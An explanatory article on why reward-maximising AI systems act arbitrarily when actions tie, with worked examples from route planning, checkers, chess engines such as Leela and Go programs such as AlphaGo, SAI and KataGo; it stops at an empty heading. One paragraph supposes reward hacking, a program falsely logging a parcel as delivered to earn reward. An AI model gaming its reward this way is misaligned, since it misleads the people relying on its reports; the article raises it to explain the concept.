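# Reward optimisation under ties: why trained AI systems act arbitrarily when several options score equally well

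## What a tie is and why the resulting choice looks odd

Designers train or program many AI systems to maximise a quantity called the objective, such as the chance of winning for a chess program or patients' survival for a program that recommends treatment. Often two or more of the available actions tie, meaning they do equally well by that measure. The objective then gives no reason to choose one over another, so the choice depends on something else, such as the order in which the program lists its options. People can find the result bizarre because they care about things the objective leaves out.

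Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. After a step or an outcome, the system receives a number, called the reward, and learns from these numbers what to do. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. An action value is the expected total reward from taking a given action and acting well from then on.

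### One decision, three options

Suppose a program chooses the route for a delivery van, and the reward is 1 if the parcel arrives by noon and 0 if it does not. The main road always gets the van there at eleven. The ring road always gets it there at five to twelve and uses twice the fuel. The third route uses a ferry that runs late one day in five. Since the reward depends only on arriving by noon, the action values are 1.0 for the main road, 1.0 for the ring road and 0.8 for the ferry.

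The instruction "take the action with the highest value" rules out the ferry but leaves both the main road and the ring road in the set of best actions (the "argmax"). A policy that takes the main road with probability p, the ring road with probability q and the ferry with probability r has an expected reward of p + q + 0.8r. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 1 − 0.2r, so only r affects the score. Always taking the main road is therefore optimal, as is always taking the ring road or tossing a coin between them. Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024) state in *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* that all optimal policies share the same values, and that breaking ties in every possible proportion yields the full set of optimal policies.

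The set of optimal policies can be very large. If a van has twenty separate deliveries, each with a short and a long route that score equally, there are 2²⁰ optimal policies, a little over a million, not counting those that involve chance. On average, these policies take the long route for ten of the deliveries.

The tie arises partly because the reward is coarse and scores both arrivals the same, although they are fifty-five minutes apart. It also arises because the definition of action value assumes good decisions afterwards, so a wrong turn at the depot gate doesn't lower the value as long as the van can still turn back and arrive by noon.

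### Ties, near-ties and the action gap

A tie occurs when two or more options share the highest action value. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, so at a tie it is zero.

Researchers measure the gap in different ways. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines it simply as the difference between the optimal action and the second best, which for the van means comparing the main road with the ring road. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the best action with the best one outside the set of maximisers, which excludes ties and gives the van a gap of 0.2. This definition suits a proof about how much experience a learner needs, since a learner loses no reward by confusing two tied actions, but it is less useful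 for predicting which of the two tied roads the van will take.

Options can also be nearly tied, when the best ones differ by less than the system can reliably measure or by less than anyone cares about. Suppose the program had only the records of 400 past trips on each road, with 388 arriving in time by the main road and 384 by the ring road. The estimated values are 0.97 and 0.96. The gap of 0.01 is smaller than its standard error, about 0.013, and another 400 trips could easily reverse the order. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on the theory of learning agents, gives the standard definition for gaps too small to care about. Under this definition, a policy is ε-optimal if its value always falls short of the best possible by less than a chosen amount ε. A company that does not mind an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of lateness could set ε at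 0.001 and accept any ε-optimal policy.

A near-tie usually matters little to the objective. According to *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014), a small gap between two actions makes a learner more likely to confuse them but also makes the resulting loss small. These losses can add up, though. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* objects that the action gap captures only the loss from departing from the best action once. Losing 0.001 at each of 200 steps adds up to 0.2, the whole difference between the main road and the ferry. The experiments in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) also showed that the gap is central to how well a system performs when it always takes the action with the highest estimated value and its estimates are only approximate. If the actions tie exactly, no loss accumulates, even over 200 arbitrary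 choices.

### Why theorists treat the choice as irrelevant

Several actions may have the best value. In defining optimal policies, Leike writes that how one breaks such a tie "is irrelevant and can be arbitrary". The agent may also choose randomly among the tied actions.

Leike defines the value of a policy as its expected future reward, possibly with later rewards weighted differently from earlier ones, and takes this value to capture exactly what the agent aims to maximise. If it does, then within the theory two actions of equal value serve the agent's aim equally well, almost by definition.

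The choice between tied options is unimportant to the people who use the system only if the objective contains everything that matters to them. The van's dispatcher cares about punctuality, but also about fuel, wear on the van and the driver's morning. When the two roads tie on punctuality, these other concerns are the only reason for the dispatcher to prefer one road to the other. If the program tosses a fair coin, the company pays for the detour on about half its trips. If the program takes the first of the tied options on its list, and the list starts with the ring road, the company pays for the detour every time. The punctuality record is perfect in both cases, so anyone who checks only that record won't notice the detours.

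A company that cared only about noon could accept Leike's remark as it stands. But few real objectives include everything a company cares about, because someone has to think of each concern, measure it and decide how much it should count.

### Picking and choosing

Philosophers discussed ties long before computers existed. In the best-known example, a hungry ass stands midway between two equal piles of hay, finds no reason to prefer either, and starves. It is called Buridan's ass after the 14th-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, who never wrote about it. Later writers used it to mock his view that a will facing two equal goods can only suspend judgement. Aristotle had already mentioned a man stuck between food and drink because he is equally hungry and thirsty. The Persian scholar Al-Ghazali imagined a man faced with two similar dates and thought he would simply take one.

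Unlike the ass, a computer program does not get stuck between equal options, because ordinary code for finding a maximum returns an item even when several are tied. But like the man with his dates, it has no reason to take that one over the others. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition, under which people choose when differences in their preferences determine which alternative they take, and pick when they are indifferent and take one anyway. In a later essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who may take only one candy from a bowl of seemingly identical ones. She adds that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by the balance of reasons, whatever the stakes. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, writes that when reasons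 fail to single out an option, the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. The van fits this description, since the order of a list caused it to take the ring road and no reason favoured that route.

Such cases are more common than the artificial examples suggest because, as Pettigrew explains in his review of *Normal Rationality*, Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, the options need not be identical. They can tie when their known differences don't affect their value, or when nobody knows what the differences are. Both situations arise in machine learning, the first when the objective omits something and the second when there is too little data to separate two options.

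The guest at the candy bowl is indifferent after taking everything into account, whereas the program's tie reflects only what its designers put into the objective. A dispatcher in its place would have had good reasons to choose the main road. A single score can also hide a conflict. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) concerns hard cases, in which each option has reasons in its favour but comparing those reasons doesn't settle which option to choose. Once a designer reduces those reasons to one number per option, the options are either ranked or tied, and the scores no longer show that the choice was hard.

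People often decide in advance how to break ties. Pettigrew's examples include a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup and a court that acquits when the evidence is evenly balanced. The shopper's rule only saves effort, so always taking the right-hand can would work just as well. The court's rule would be harder to reverse, because acquitting the guilty seems a lesser wrong than convicting the innocent. It also prevents the injustice that would result if judges broke ties at random or on some irrelevant factor.

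### Why observers find it strange

Taking the ring road looks incompetent to an onlooker because it wastes fuel and leaves five minutes to spare. But the objective includes neither fuel nor spare time, and the route was perfect by the program's only measure. Spectators were similarly puzzled by odd moves from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. A program that learns to treat sepsis with survival as its only reward raises the same difficulty, with much more at stake.

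Regular behaviour is weak evidence of a preference when a fixed tie-breaker would produce the same regularity. An onlooker who sees the van take the ring road every morning expects a reason, and may naturally infer that the program favours that road, perhaps because it has detected something about the traffic. Pettigrew reports that Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser warned against this inference about people. They argued that when a shopper always takes the left-hand can, the habit does not show a preference for it, because it comes from indifference. Users are probably most tempted to look for a hidden plan in systems known for their skill, since they have often seen a puzzling move turn out well.

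A selection effect also makes the behaviour look more perverse than it is. Observers notice a tie only when the tie-breaker picks an option they dislike, so most ties go undetected, including those where it happens to pick the main road.

### Three things that resemble a tie

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose road works cut the chance of arriving on time to 0.7 on both roads, and the program can log a parcel as delivered without sending the van. If the reward depends on the log, the false entry scores 1.0, while the ferry, the best way to actually deliver the parcel, scores 0.8. Because the false entry scores strictly higher, changing the tie-breaker will not stop the program from choosing it, and the designers have to repair the measurement or the objective. On an ordinary day, however, the false entry and the main road tie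 at 1.0, and a second criterion applied only among the best options would be enough to rule out the false entry.

An error is a choice that scores lower than another available option under the objective. A program that sends the van to the ferry on an ordinary day gives up 0.2 of expected reward, and better data or more training should correct that. Neither would remove a tie, which remains even when the program has learned every value perfectly. Near-ties are harder to tell from errors, because a program that prefers the ring road after 400 noisy trips may be slightly wrong or not wrong at all.

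Randomness can also have a purpose. If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, all three moves tie with an expected score of 0 against an opponent who plays each a third of the time. But a player who always plays rock will lose every round once the opponent switches to paper. Even a player who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. Only the equal mixture guarantees an average of 0 against everyone, so the player has a strong reason to randomise. Learning systems also take some random actions during training to discover what those actions are worth. Neither reason applies to the van, which has no opponent and, once its values are known, nothing to discover. Its dispatcher could still toss a coin between the two roads, but Stone separates a formal lottery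 of that kind from picking, and a program that takes the first best item on its list is not using a lottery.

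## Checkers and chess: holding a won game without winning it

The delivery van could take either of the two tied roads and still reach the customer before noon, so an arbitrary choice did no harm. In a board game, a tied move can leave the player no closer to winning and facing the same choice on the next turn. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how this hampered one of the first programs that learned from experience.

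### Samuel's two kings

Samuel's program ran on an IBM 704. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and worked backwards from those scores, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. It also learned by rote, storing the positions it met with their scores and reusing the scores in later games. Each stored score already included several moves of look-ahead, so the program could effectively look further ahead as its memory grew.

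In checkers, two kings can beat one from practically any arrangement of the pieces. Samuel supposed that the program had stored all these arrangements, each with a winning score. The look-ahead would then find a win whichever move it considered. Perhaps only one move led directly to the end of the game while the others wasted time, but all scored the same. More learning made this worse, since each newly stored win removed another difference between the moves' scores.

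His remedy was to count how many ply (moves by one side) away each result lay. At first the program used this count as a further criterion for choosing between positions. Later he built it into the score, shrinking the score's magnitude slightly for every ply between the position and the result. Suppose a win scores 100, a loss scores −100, and each ply reduces the magnitude by 1. A win three ply away is then worth 97 and a win nine ply away 91, so the program chooses the quicker win. A loss three ply away is worth −97 and a loss nine ply away −91, so a losing program delays the loss as long as it can.

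Samuel called this a sense of direction. He wrote that it was very important even in a program that did no learning, and that several early attempts at learning failed because they did not properly account for it.

### A win that needs ten moves

Suppose a chess program has a won position that takes ten useful moves to finish. Each turn offers one useful move and nine that waste a turn but undo nothing. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Because the program can still win after any of these ten options, they all have an action value of 1. If it chooses among them at random, it plays the useful move one turn in ten and needs 100 turns to win, on average.

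Chess does not allow that much time. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. If the ten useful moves include neither, the program has fifty turns and will make about five useful moves on average. Its chance of making all ten is about 2.5%. In a real game, the odds would be worse because wasted moves often undo progress.

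Including the move counter in the value helps only a little. With fifty turns left and ten useful moves to make, the program can waste forty turns and still win, so the tie persists until it has wasted all forty. If it chooses at random, that takes about 44 turns, including four or five in which it makes a useful move by chance. After that, only the useful move keeps the win, so that move is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0. The program then plays the last five or six moves correctly and usually wins on the fiftieth turn. If its estimate of the moves still needed is too low by even one, it starts too late and the game is a draw.

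If a task has no time limit and future rewards are not discounted, a policy can take a highest-valued action at every step and still never collect the reward. If the program breaks ties by taking the first of the best moves on a list, and a harmless move always heads the list, it will play harmless moves for ever and never win. Each of these moves has the highest possible action value, but that value is calculated on the assumption that good moves will follow, and the program never makes them. The van avoids this problem because its day ends after a fixed number of deliveries.

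### Discounting and its price

Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each turn of waiting. With a factor of 0.99, a useful move that leads to a win nine turns later is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. A harmless move that delays the win by one more turn is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The useful move is now strictly better, and a program with exact values wins in ten turns.

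Noise in the program's estimates can easily hide a gap as small as 0.009, though. The gap also shrinks as the win gets further away. With n useful moves still to make, it equals 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.01 at the last move but less than 0.004 when the win is a hundred moves away. Samuel's deduction per ply is the same at any distance from the win.

Discounting also changes choices between options that weren't tied. Suppose the program could gamble on a move that wins at once 92% of the time and loses otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.92 and the certain win in ten moves is worth 0.914, so the program would accept an 8% risk of losing to save nine turns. A factor of 0.999 prevents this, because the certain win is then worth 0.991. But it also shrinks the difference in value between making progress and delaying a turn to about 0.001. A tie-breaker that never overrides the chance of winning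 has to be this weak, so it works only if the program's estimates are accurate.

### A chess bot that passed up mate in three

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess bot that shows the problem clearly because it does not look ahead. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games. They then trained a neural network to predict these estimates. The bot plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

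When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. The researchers converted every such report to a 100% chance of winning, which erased the difference between a mate in two and a mate in twenty. They also sorted the percentages into 128 equal bins, the top one starting at 99.2%. Under their conversion formula, any advantage greater than about thirteen pawns falls into that bin, so many moves in an overwhelmingly winning position can get the same training label.

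In one game against a human, the bot could have forced mate in three with a knight check, but it gave a different knight check that led to mate in five. The delay wouldn't matter if the bot then carried out the plan, but it has no record of its earlier moves and may start on another plan the next turn. Ruoss and colleagues report that it sometimes drew or even lost such games, because small chances of a mistake add up as a game drags on. The quick win and the slow win are therefore not really tied for a player that makes mistakes. If the risk of a serious blunder were one in two hundred per move, it would come to about 5% over ten moves and 39% over a hundred.

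The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish decide. If the bot's five best moves all score above 99%, and Stockfish confirms this, the bot plays whichever one Stockfish ranks highest. The largest version of the network was rated 2895 against humans on the website Lichess but only 2299 against other bots. One of the researchers' three explanations for this gap is that humans tend to resign hopeless positions, whereas bots make their opponent finish the game.

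### Shuffling and strange promotions in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that volunteers train with donated computing power. It follows the design of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) reports that Leela overtook AlphaZero's published playing strength in 2020. Leela's training rewarded only the result of the game, so a fast win earned no more than a slow one. After reaching an overwhelming position, Leela often moved its pieces about without finishing the game, which its followers called "shuffling".

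In *Leela endgame training?*, a thread on a computer chess forum, one user complained that Leela played a simple queen ending aimlessly. Another blamed a recent change in training and said Leela would reshuffle its pieces for a while, then start converting the win just before the fifty-move draw. The ten-move example plays out the same way when the value includes the counter. Eric Bonneau explained that once a training game got down to five pieces, the new method replaced its outcome with the known result under perfect play. This gave the network more accurate values, but all won positions got the same label, so the label did not reward progress towards the win.

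Haque and colleagues tested Leela on all the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, about 20.7 million positions. A strong version, searching 400 simulated continuations per move, made only 714 mistakes, roughly one in every 29,000 positions. But they counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a player could shuffle its pieces for forty moves without making progress and still score perfectly. They left open how often Leela would keep a winning position while moving further from mate, and so run into the fifty-move rule. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a later talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues, extended the tests to a five-piece ending but again did not measure whether Leela won in the fewest moves.

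Leela also gave pieces away. In April 2020 a user called 123 (2020) raised the subject in the project's discussion group, under the title *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* Dietrich Kappe, who had trained special endgame networks, answered that the results were quite good and the games "just ugly". Another member, glbchess64, explained that Leela gives up pieces when it estimates that doing so won't worsen the result, and that this need not lower its rating, because ratings depend on points, not material. They also recalled that earlier attempts to make the endgames look better had made Leela less effective.

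Warren D. Smith objected that two moves can tie against a perfect opponent and still differ greatly against a fallible one. He pointed to a drawn tournament game in which Leela gave up its queen. The position was probably a draw before and after, so the move was not a mistake by the usual standard. But against a human, keeping the queen would have preserved a real chance of winning. Smith suggested also training Leela in games where one side had more time than the other, so that it would face weaker and stronger opponents.

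The promotions drew the most attention. A pawn that crosses the board becomes a piece of the player's choice, nearly always a queen. In a game against the program Chiron, Leela sacrificed queens and then promoted one pawn to a rook and another to a knight. Rensch, in *The Day Leela Changed Computer Chess*, introduced the game by asking whether an artificial intelligence can learn to troll. In *Theory*, a player posting as SmurfOnSteroids suggested a more practical reason: a rook or knight makes the rest of the game simpler, because a queen controls so many squares that it can accidentally cause stalemate, a draw in which the opponent has no legal move. The moves alone don't show whether Leela estimated a slightly higher risk of stalemate with a queen, which would give it a reason for its choice, or scored the promotions equally.

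A needless underpromotion can prevent a win when the player lacks the skill to finish. In *Automate underpromotes, the draws in Bishop and Kinght endgame*, Sven-Oliver describes a game on Chess.com in which Stockfish, searching only a few moves ahead, had a knight and a pawn against a bare king. It promoted the pawn to a bishop and then failed to give mate. A queen would have made mate easy. A bishop and knight can also force it, but the technique is long and difficult.

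### The moves left head

Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (May 2020) announced a remedy much like Samuel's. The developers added a "moves left head", an extra output of the neural network that predicts how much longer the game will last. Game length can separate winning moves in chess, which lacks the final margin of victory that some Go programs use for this purpose. The developers hoped that the search would use the prediction to take shorter routes to a win, and that using it in training games would teach the network itself to shuffle less.

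During its search, the chess program Leela Chess Zero gives a move a small bonus if the move is expected to shorten a game Leela is winning or lengthen one it is losing. The program multiplies the predicted change in length by a constant, caps the result, and scales it by how decided the game looks. In the final of season 21 of TCEC, a championship for chess programs, the constant was 0.0088 and the cap was 0.1. Before scaling, a move that shortened a winning game by ten moves gained 0.088, and the bonus stopped growing at about eleven moves. Leela values positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so the full bonus was a twentieth of the range.

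The developers introduced the feature cautiously. According to the release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.26.0-rc1*, the next version came with a network that had the new head, but the bonus was off by default because its threshold was set to 1.0, which no position can exceed. According to the same notes, the order in which the program generated moves had until then always dominated tie-breaks in the search. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0* shows that version 0.28 changed the default settings for the moves left head, and that version 0.30 raised the default threshold from 0 to 0.8 and made the bonus take effect gradually.

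Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists a default cap of 0.03 on the bonus and the threshold of 0.80. A bonus this small can separate moves that are all winning, but it cannot make up for a loss of more than a few hundredths in value. It also applies only when the game is nearly decided, unlike a uniform discount, whose main drawback is that it rewards haste in every position. The developers still maintain the moves left head, as shown by a bug fix listed in NewReleases' *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1* from November 2025.

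It is harder to establish how much the head reduced shuffling. Pfannschmidt (2020), in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, predicted "much less shuffling in won positions" for a small test network, and recommended much stronger settings, with a cap of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, to anyone who wanted to see the effect. The release notes do not give the number of wasted moves or the average length of won games before and after the change. The later changes to the defaults do show that the developers came to consider the bonus safe enough to leave on.

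### Why tablebases need a second measure

An endgame tablebase is a complete record of perfect play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. The Syzygy tablebases cover all positions with up to seven pieces. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* puts the number of seven-piece positions at about 424 trillion. One set of files gives the outcome of each position, and chess programs consult it constantly to decide which endgames to aim for. Although these files contain no errors, a program that relied on them alone could move its pieces back and forth for ever without winning, because every move that keeps the win has the same entry.

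A second set of files therefore records a distance. Syzygy uses the distance to zeroing, which is the number of moves until a capture or pawn move resets the fifty-move counter, or until mate if that comes sooner. Other tablebases record the distance to mate, which is the number of moves until mate when the winner takes the shortest route and the loser resists for as long as possible.

Minimising distance to mate and minimising distance to zeroing can lead to different moves. Suppose White can force mate in six moves without a capture, or can take a pawn at once and then needs twelve more moves. A player minimising distance to mate chooses the six-move win, while one minimising distance to zeroing takes the pawn, because the capture resets the counter after one move, even though the game then lasts thirteen. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, distance to zeroing can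 produce much longer and uglier wins than distance to mate.

But following distance to mate can turn a win into a draw. Suppose the shortest mate takes sixty moves without a capture or pawn move, while another line wins a piece on move forty and mates on move seventy. A player following distance to mate chooses the first line, and the opponent claims a draw after fifty moves. A player following distance to zeroing chooses the second and wins. Neither method can win every position that would be won without the fifty-move rule. revoof describes one in which the defender can delay White's winning capture for 1,034 half-moves, about ten times as long as the rule allows.

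Programs can combine these measures with their own evaluation of the moves. Leela has an option that restricts it to the winning moves with the shortest distance to zeroing, but it is off by default, so the network chooses among the wins. python-chess's *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing* explains that following the distance to zeroing guarantees the win, though not always by the most straightforward route. Stockfish therefore calculates its own moves, checks them against the distances, and follows the tablebase only when it can't win on its own.

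## Go: moves played when every move wins or every move loses

Leela Chess Zero could give up a queen and still win, but the result wouldn't show the loss because chess has no winning margin. Go games end with a score, so they do have a margin. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and each earns a point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end. White, who moves second, receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. The higher total wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

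### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whom he called the best player of the last decade, by four games to one. The program combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe its training in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, to predict experts' moves in 30 million positions. It picked the expert's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin, and 0 for every move before the end. Finally, they trained a value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, to predict which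 side would win.

To choose a move, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation took the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move and u is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom visited. At the edge of the explored tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position with the value network and with a rollout, a fast game played to the end by a simpler policy. The strongest version weighted the two results equally. AlphaGo then updated Q for every move along the path. When the search ended, it played the most visited move.

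If all the Q values are equal, only the bonus separates the moves. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that with this kind of formula, visits then become roughly proportional to the policy network's probabilities. In an exact tie, AlphaGo would therefore tend to play the move its policy network predicted an expert was most likely to play, which would usually look sensible. Small errors in Q can easily override that tendency.

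### Where a point stops mattering

Suppose two moves each win 99% of the time, one by half a point and the other by ten. AlphaGo's objective scores them equally. Now suppose the ten-point move is slightly safer and wins 99.1% of the time. If the program tests each move with 1,000 simulated games, the standard error of each estimate is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. That is three times the difference between the moves, so the program would rank the worse one first more than a third of the time. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 80,000 games per move, assuming the simulations are unbiased. More searching does not necessarily correct errors in the value network.

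Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, give a formula for the relation between points and winning chances. With d for a player's expected lead after komi, and x for any extra bonus points, the chance of winning is

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d + x))).

The parameter β measures how settled the score is. A half-point lead with β = 9.2 and a ten-point lead with β = 0.46 both give a 99% chance of winning. In the first game almost nothing is left to decide, while in the second a large area is still in dispute.

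The slope of this curve is βρ(1 − ρ). The slope is 0.25β in an even game but about 0.01β when the chance of winning is 99% or 1%, so an extra point then adds only about 1/25 as much to the chance of winning. At these extremes the objective is saturated, or so close to its highest or lowest possible value that further differences barely change it. A survival objective can saturate in the same way for patients near death.

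### Points given away in won games

Irpan, who had used similar search methods in his own research, wrote notes after each game of the match. He reported that AlphaGo gave up free points late in the second game, and that many commentators called one such move a mistake. Morandin and colleagues cite moves 210 and 214 of a game in a published analysis as further examples, and add that AlphaGo's games that went to a final score often contain such moves.

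However, a lost point doesn't prove that AlphaGo's options were tied. Irpan thought AlphaGo gave up points to make winning more likely. If one move wins by a single point 90% of the time and another wins by ten points 80% of the time, the moves aren't tied, and a program that maximises its chance of winning should take the first. MIT Technology Review's *Go master salvages a victory* quotes a similar view from the website Go Game Guru, which credits AlphaGo with managing risk more precisely than people can. Irpan added that people chase a larger lead because they don't trust their own predictions, whereas AlphaGo's percentages already allow for uncertainty. This argument holds only if those percentages are accurate.

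Morandin and colleagues measured this behaviour in Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the design of AlphaGo's successor. It played 200 games as White against a weaker network on a 9×9 board and won them all. SAI, the researchers' own program, played the same opponent while aiming for a high score, and won 194 of 200. Two strong amateurs judged 20 won games from each program without knowing which was which. They found no suboptimal moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. Leela Zero's average margin was 6.3 points and SAI's was 16.0.

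This comparison shows that Leela Zero failed to take points it could have had, but not why. It also won six more games, so it may have been trading points for safety, or it may just have been the stronger program. To separate these explanations, the same network has to play both ways, first for the win alone and then for points as well.

### Why the score makes a poor reward

Rewarding the program for its final margin, the obvious fix, leads to weaker play. Morandin, Amato and colleagues' earlier paper, also titled *SAI*, explains why. The search averages results over many continuations, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of a narrow one. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of 0.45 points. Another move wins by 40 points 20% of the time and otherwise loses by five, for an average of 4 points.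 A program that maximises its average margin chooses the second move and loses four games out of five.

They also argue in their 2019 paper that rewarding the score is likely to make training unstable, because a single point can change the winner. SAI and KataGo, the program Wu describes, therefore keep the win in the objective and use the score to choose between moves that win about equally often.

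### SAI and the imaginary handicap

SAI's network predicts the expected lead and β, which together give the chance of winning at every possible komi. To train it on lopsided positions, the researchers started some training games from the middle of earlier ones, changing komi so that the network predicted an even chance of winning.

When SAI is winning, it can evaluate moves as if it had to give its opponent extra points. Two settings, λ and μ, control how many. Each lies between 0 and 1, with μ no larger than λ. For either setting η, the program finds the handicap x_η at which its chance of winning from the current position s would be

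ρ_s(x_η) = 0.5η + (1 − η)ρ_s(0).

A setting of 0 means no handicap, and a setting of 1 means the handicap that makes the game even. SAI values a later position r by its average chance of winning over all the handicaps between the two:

ν(r) = 1/(x_λ − x_μ) × ∫ ρ_r(u) du, from u = x_μ to u = x_λ.

If λ and μ are equal, the search uses the single handicap x_λ. It compares all moves over the same range of handicaps, because otherwise a blunder would shrink the handicap and seem less bad than it is.

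If β = 1 and two moves lead by ten and nine points, their ordinary winning chances differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. SAI values them at about 93% and 87% when λ = 1 and μ = 0, and at 50% and 27% when both settings are 1.

Morandin and colleagues tried these settings with three strong networks. The table shows their average results as White. The margins count only games that SAI won. In the last column, SAI's opponent was the same network playing normally.

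| Setting | Wins against a weak network | Average margin against it | Wins against the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 (winning chance only) | 97.2% | 7.5 points | 69.2% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 96.5% | 16.6 points | 57.3% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0, used only above a 70% chance of winning | 95.8% | 21.3 points | 64.3% |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 80.8% | 31.2 points | 43.8% |

Against the weak network, changing the setting from the first row to the second more than doubled the margin, while the fall in wins was too small to distinguish from chance. The networks had learned enough to take those extra points and could do so at almost no risk, so neither a lack of knowledge nor caution explains why they had left them. In these games the moves tied or nearly tied. Against an equal opponent, the same change lowered the win rate by about 12 percentage points. Irpan's explanation fits those games better,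 because playing for extra points reduced the chance of winning.

The last row shows the results of always playing for points. The networks' win rate against themselves as Black, the side komi put at a disadvantage, fell from 30.0% to 0.5%. Switching the handicap on only when SAI was clearly ahead recovered most of the lost strength. With λ = 1, μ = 0 and the 70% threshold, Black won 32.0% of games, no worse than in ordinary play.

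A match against Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength, gives weaker evidence of the same kind. SAI played only to win and took the first game by 2.5 points, and the researchers suspected it of wasting points from move 20 onwards. After each SAI win, they increased its handicap by two points. SAI won with handicaps of two and four points and lost with six.

### KataGo's reward for points

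KataGo adds points directly to the objective, much as Samuel's checkers program deducted a little for delay. Wu writes x for the final score difference. A win earns 1 and a loss −1, and to this the program adds

u_score = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here b is the width of the board and c sets how much points matter. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the score its network predicts, so that the reward changes fastest near the likely final score. The final score is unknown during the search, so KataGo averages the reward over a bell curve with the mean and spread its network predicts.

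With c = 0.4 on a full-size board, finishing one point above the expected score adds about 0.013. Finishing 40 points above it adds 0.29, but another 40 points adds only 0.05. This flattening prevents a remote chance of a huge win from dominating the sum, which was the problem with average scores. The score term also stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so a certain win beats a certain loss whatever the margins.

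KataGo's score bonus still does more than break ties. One percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02, so KataGo would give up about two thirds of a percentage point of winning chance for one extra point on the board. If we ignore the spread of possible scores, the ten-point win in the two-move example is worth about 0.12 more than the half-point win, so KataGo would choose the move leading to it even if that move were five percentage points less likely to win. Leela Chess Zero's default bonus for shorter games is too small to outweigh a gap that large.

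Wu introduced the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. The program still became very strong, winning 239, 246 and 254 games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after training with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu also found that learning to predict the score and the owner of each intersection sped up training. Without those predictions, the program's rating after about two days was 1139 instead of 1329. But none of Wu's comparison runs removed only the reward for points, so the effect of that reward on strength is unknown.

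Some ties remain even when the reward includes points. If passing and playing on would lead to identical scores, both earn the same reward, so Wu added a tiny bias towards passing to finish games sooner. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, found subtler cases by testing the program on endgame puzzles that another program can solve exactly. In one set of 125 positions, a strong network with a short search found a move that kept the best possible result 97.6% of the time, but found the move that improved the position most only 85% of the time. All moves that keep the best possible result lead to the same score against perfect play, so a reward for points differs between them only if the opponent might make a mistake.

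The same tests give a practical reason to prefer a larger lead. In one puzzle, KataGo's estimates made winning and losing moves look tied, with high winning chances for both, and a longer search led it to switch from a winning move to a losing one. When KataGo played full endings against the exact solver from positions it should have won, it kept the win 90.8% of the time in one set. A lead of several points can survive a small mistake of this kind, which would erase a half-point lead.

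### Lee Sedol's move 78

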